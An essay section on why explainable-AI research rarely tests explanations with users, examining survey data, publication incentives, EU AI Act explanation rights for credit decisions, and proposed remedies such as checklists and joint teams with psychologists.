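The answers about choosing a method suggest that people may neglect the psychological principles without rejecting them, simply because the principles are harder to put into practice. SHAP is a software package with instructions, so an engineer at the bank could use it to produce a table of shares in an afternoon. The same engineer would have to work out from a paper what to build to help applicants explain the decision to themselves.

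Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that their sample may be biased, because people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. That would mainly inflate the number who said the method had helped them at least moderately, which was 26 of 34. At least seven of those 26 must also have been among the 15 who said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Even if the sample were random, it is so small that the true share who ran user studies could be anywhere from about 5 to 27 per cent. The question was also about correctness, so people who had run a study to see whether an explanation was useful may not have mentioned it.

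Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude from this survey and their count of papers that the core problem is misalignment, meaning that researchers don't connect what an explanation is for with how they test it and how people will use it. For example, researchers might promise to help loan officers, test their method by deleting inputs, and never specify what an officer should do with the result. The team doesn't blame a lack of awareness, because position papers have asked for clearer goals and better tests for years.

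Some of the answers fit this diagnosis. Twenty of the 34 wanted their explanations to enhance trust, which is a goal about people, but only four of the 34 reported a user study. At least 16 therefore aimed to enhance trust without reporting a study that could show whether they had.

However, the survey doesn't rule out unfamiliarity, which Mueller and colleagues stress. It didn't measure what respondents knew about psychology, and one of the two most common difficulties was not knowing how to check an explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and others had published a checklist and rating scales for that purpose in 2018, and some of those 15 people might have used them had they known about them. The two diagnoses also concern different kinds of knowledge, since a researcher can know that users matter without knowing how to find out what users understood. Moshkovitz and colleagues are probably right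 that repeating the general message won't help much, but training in the methods still could.

### What studies cost and what reviewers reward

User studies take time and money. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that this puts machine-learning researchers off, though they describe the point as anecdotal. None of the difficulties listed in their survey concerns the time or money that user studies take, so its results can't confirm the suggestion or rule it out.

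The cost of a study depends heavily on who takes part. At 12 dollars an hour, 200 online workers who each spend 20 minutes on a task cost 800 dollars before fees, and 200 loan officers would cost far more. Designing the study and getting ethical approval may take weeks more. Still, researchers in human-computer interaction face the same costs and run more studies, so cost can't be the whole explanation. It explains even less of the neglect of psychology, because the bank's developers could read Miller's survey for free and need no participants to replace the average applicant with one who only just passed.

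Researchers may be more willing to run user studies if doing so improves their chances of publication. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to count formulating a problem, designing an evaluation and integrating explanations into people's work as contributions in themselves. Pičulin and colleagues ask the AI community to value good user studies more. The complaint that this work is undervalued is plausible, because a new method with a better score is easy to credit, while a user study may take months and find that the method doesn't help anyone.

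The usual evidence that reviewers favour new methods is that 77 per cent of the 617 papers proposed one. But that figure covers only accepted papers. If the share was the same among rejected papers, reviewers weren't filtering out other kinds of work. There is some reason to suspect this. Srinivas and others organised a workshop at NeurIPS in 2023 specifically to publicise practical applications of XAI, and they were surprised by how few people submitted papers on applications.

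The workshop doesn't show that reviewers aren't to blame, though, because researchers choose projects long before they see a call for workshop papers and may choose with the main conferences in mind. A better test would be to compare the review scores of XAI submissions with and without user studies at ICLR, which publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. If the scores were similar, the complaint about reviewers would be much weaker, although researchers who believed it might still avoid user studies.

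### Building for oneself

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg take their phrase about inmates from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. Cooper argued that software is often badly designed because programmers, rather than interaction designers, make the design decisions and end up designing for themselves. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg think XAI risks the same problem, and they include themselves when they write that "most of us as AI researchers" build explanations for ourselves. They admit that their title is tongue-in-cheek but consider the parallel real.

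This mistake is easy to make. The engineer who built the bank's table knows that it compares people with the average applicant, so the table seems clear. Writing the software would not reveal that applicants read it differently.

Many researchers build explanations for people like themselves. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 21 of the 34 intended their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 17 for experts in other fields and 10 for non-experts. This is fine when the user is a developer. Naiseh and colleagues point out that methods such as SHAP and LIME are mainly intended for data scientists and engineers, who use them to debug their models. It becomes a problem when a bank sends the same output to a borrower. The 15 people who had difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users may have faced this problem.

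Explanation methods don't reliably work even for machine-learning experts, so designing for oneself can't be the only problem. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misread SHAP's charts and overlooked planted faults. Researchers may be making a more basic mistake by trusting their own impression of an explanation, whoever is going to use it.

Mueller and colleagues blame developers' assumption that a system becomes explainable once an algorithm generates a generic explanation and the system delivers it. A developer who assumes this will try to improve the explanation itself, perhaps by sharpening a saliency map, and will have no reason to ask what the user already believes or wants to know next. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly write that explanations are often "generated and discarded" without leading to any action.

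It is hard to tell whether researchers publish static explanations because they believe an explanation is a product rather than a process, or because static explanations are convenient. Conference papers need results that fit in a table, and other people can easily download and compare a software function that takes a model and a case and returns some numbers. Researchers may publish such a function even if they agree with Hoffman and colleagues that explaining is a process. Language models have made it much easier to build explanations that answer follow-up questions. If researchers keep producing static charts anyway, the belief is probably part of the cause.

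Developers may also assume that certain properties make explanations helpful. Mueller and colleagues give simplicity as an example, and the practitioners in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* valued simplicity and faithfulness above other properties. Simplicity is also easy to measure by counting features. Psychology gives the assumption some support, since people tend to prefer simple explanations, but a developer who cuts a table to two rows for that reason may not know whether people will understand more. In Kulesza's experiment with song recommendations, people formed better mental models from more complete explanations.

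Some people in the survey also assumed that their explanations were correct. Of the eight who didn't check, five assumed this because the explanations matched their expectations. Matching expectations makes an explanation plausible, but a false explanation can be plausible too.

### Too vague to use, or left for later

Perhaps researchers know the principles but can't build anything from them. Wang and colleagues made this complaint in 2019, and Mueller and colleagues concede that not all the principles they collected from earlier research are "immediately actionable".

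The history of counterfactuals supports this explanation. The idea that people prefer contrasts was no more precise than the idea that they explain things to themselves, but Wachter and colleagues turned counterfactuals into an equation that a computer could solve, and other researchers then produced about a hundred counterfactual methods. Self-explanation has no such equation and has attracted less interest. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite counterfactual research as an example of research with a well-defined goal. However, counterfactuals also appealed to researchers for legal reasons, so precision may not fully explain their popularity. Researchers mainly adopted the equation; fewer than a third of the papers that Keane and colleagues examined reported a user study.

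Machine-learning researchers tolerate a lot of vagueness elsewhere, which counts against vagueness as the reason they underuse the principles. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 11 per cent of the papers they examined claimed to define explainability or interpretability mathematically. Nearly a third were about explanations based on concepts, although researchers have no agreed definition of a concept. LIME's users must choose how far the altered copies of a case may differ from the original, and it isn't clear what that choice is supposed to mean for the explanation. Researchers who accept all this can't easily dismiss a principle about context for being imprecise.

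The most favourable explanation is that researchers have deliberately put faithfulness first and will turn to users later. If so, papers without user studies should test faithfulness. Of the 617 papers, 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness and 11 per cent claimed a user study, so at least 33 per cent claimed neither. Putting faithfulness first can't explain those papers, though it may explain many of the others, particularly those about the inner workings of models, which are intended for specialists. But researchers may also have chosen faithfulness tests because they are cheaper than user studies, and these figures don't show which reason applied.

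Moshkovitz and colleagues set aside nine respondents, who used only models that people can read directly and so didn't have to worry about whether a separate explanation was faithful. If that worry keeps researchers from studying users, these nine should have been more likely to run user studies. Three of them did, compared with four of the other 34. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the groups are too small to show much.

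### What European law requires

If a bank had to show that applicants understood its refusal letters, it would want methods tested on applicants. The EU's AI Act has two relevant provisions, both about "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of a provider, the company that develops a system, to a deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and must supply comprehensible instructions. Article 13 gives the provider no duties to the refused applicant, but Article 86 lets people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly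 significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if no other EU law already provides the same right.

| Provision | Who must explain | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit assessment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person who asks | 2 August 2026 |

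The dates differ because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the sections that contain Article 13. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendment doesn't change the dates of obligations it doesn't address. Article 86 should therefore have applied since August.

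It is not yet clear how useful the right is. Article 86 covers only decisions that involve high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. An applicant refused in December 2026 may therefore have a right to an explanation that depends on a legal category not yet in force. The Act generally covers operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed rules apply only if the systems' design later changes significantly. A private bank that installed its scoring software in 2027 and never changed it might never have to comply.

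Neither article requires anyone to test whether people understand what they receive. An applicant could argue that a table most readers misinterpret isn't "clear and meaningful", but the bank could reply that every number in it is correct. Technical standards might settle this, because the Act presumes that companies following the official standards comply with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still developing the rest, which could still include tests with users.

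The EU's AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act so that organisations must support the development of AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level. It cites the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. A bank must therefore take steps to help its loan officers understand the scoring software, but it doesn't have to show that they understand it.

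Regulation doesn't seem to motivate much research so far. Only three of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey gave compliance as a goal of their project. But *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* reports that researchers and practitioners both see explainability as essential for meeting legal requirements. Both results could be right if people cite the law as a reason for the field to exist but seldom think about it during a particular project. Also, most of the 34 were academics, who, unlike lenders, don't have to justify loan decisions to borrowers.

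The General Data Protection Regulation helped make counterfactual explanations popular in XAI research, although it didn't require anyone to test whether people understood them.

### Matching remedies to causes

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for XAI papers. Under it, a paper should define its goal precisely for an intended use and audience, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, describe a real application, and test the explanation with people in that setting. The bank's table would easily meet most of these criteria, because its claim about how far each input moved the score is precise, it passes a deletion test, and refusing loans is a real application. Testing the table with applicants would show that they misread it. The developers might notice the problem even earlier if defining the goal required them to write down what an applicant is supposed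 to do after reading the table.

The checklist therefore addresses misalignment well, and its first question is easy to answer. It does less about unfamiliarity, since a paper could meet all five criteria without using any psychology. It also depends on authors taking it seriously, because those who resent the last criterion could meet it by asking ten students whether the table is clear. Srinivas writes that a paper isn't bad for lacking some of these elements, and admits that the team's own papers don't always have them. That is fair for a voluntary list, but such a list won't change what gets researchers published.

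Changing how reviewers judge papers would address that directly, but only if the reviewers could tell a good user study from a bad one. Many of them are the same machine-learning researchers who, according to Mueller and colleagues, lack training in these methods. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) finds that many studies leave out participants' characteristics, describe the procedure unclearly or don't specify their measures, and recommends standard guidelines on what to report. Such guidelines would at least help reviewers notice what was missing. They wouldn't increase the number of user studies, and might slightly reduce it because each study would take more work.

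Naiseh and colleagues offer 17 cards for interface designers who don't know enough about AI. Each card describes a problem, such as users who skim explanations, and suggests good practice. So far they have tried the cards only on language models, asking GPT-4, Gemini and Llama to follow them. When asked to explain a refused loan, one model began with a short statement that the applicant's income was too low and put the details in expandable sections. Naiseh and colleagues count this as a success, and the layout does suit a hurried reader. But a card about layout doesn't help a designer choose which reason to put first. The refused applicant in the running example would read the opening line about income and try to earn more, although putting the same amount towards debts would help twice as much.

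Joint teams address more of the causes than any other proposal. A psychologist knows the research and has run studies before. Not having built the table, they also won't find it clear just because it is familiar. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg want social scientists to help design the models of explanation as well as the experiments. A psychologist who joins after the software is finished can only report that people misunderstand it. Chen and Talwalkar's group built a tool with an expert in peer review, and it helped people more than standard explanations did, which is encouraging but only one case.

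These teams wouldn't have to run a user study for every new algorithm. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg accept simpler substitutes, especially for methods at an early stage. But joint work doesn't remove the difference in rewards between the two fields. A machine-learning researcher who spends a year working with a psychologist on refusal letters still needs a conference that will accept the paper even if the new letter works no better than the old one.
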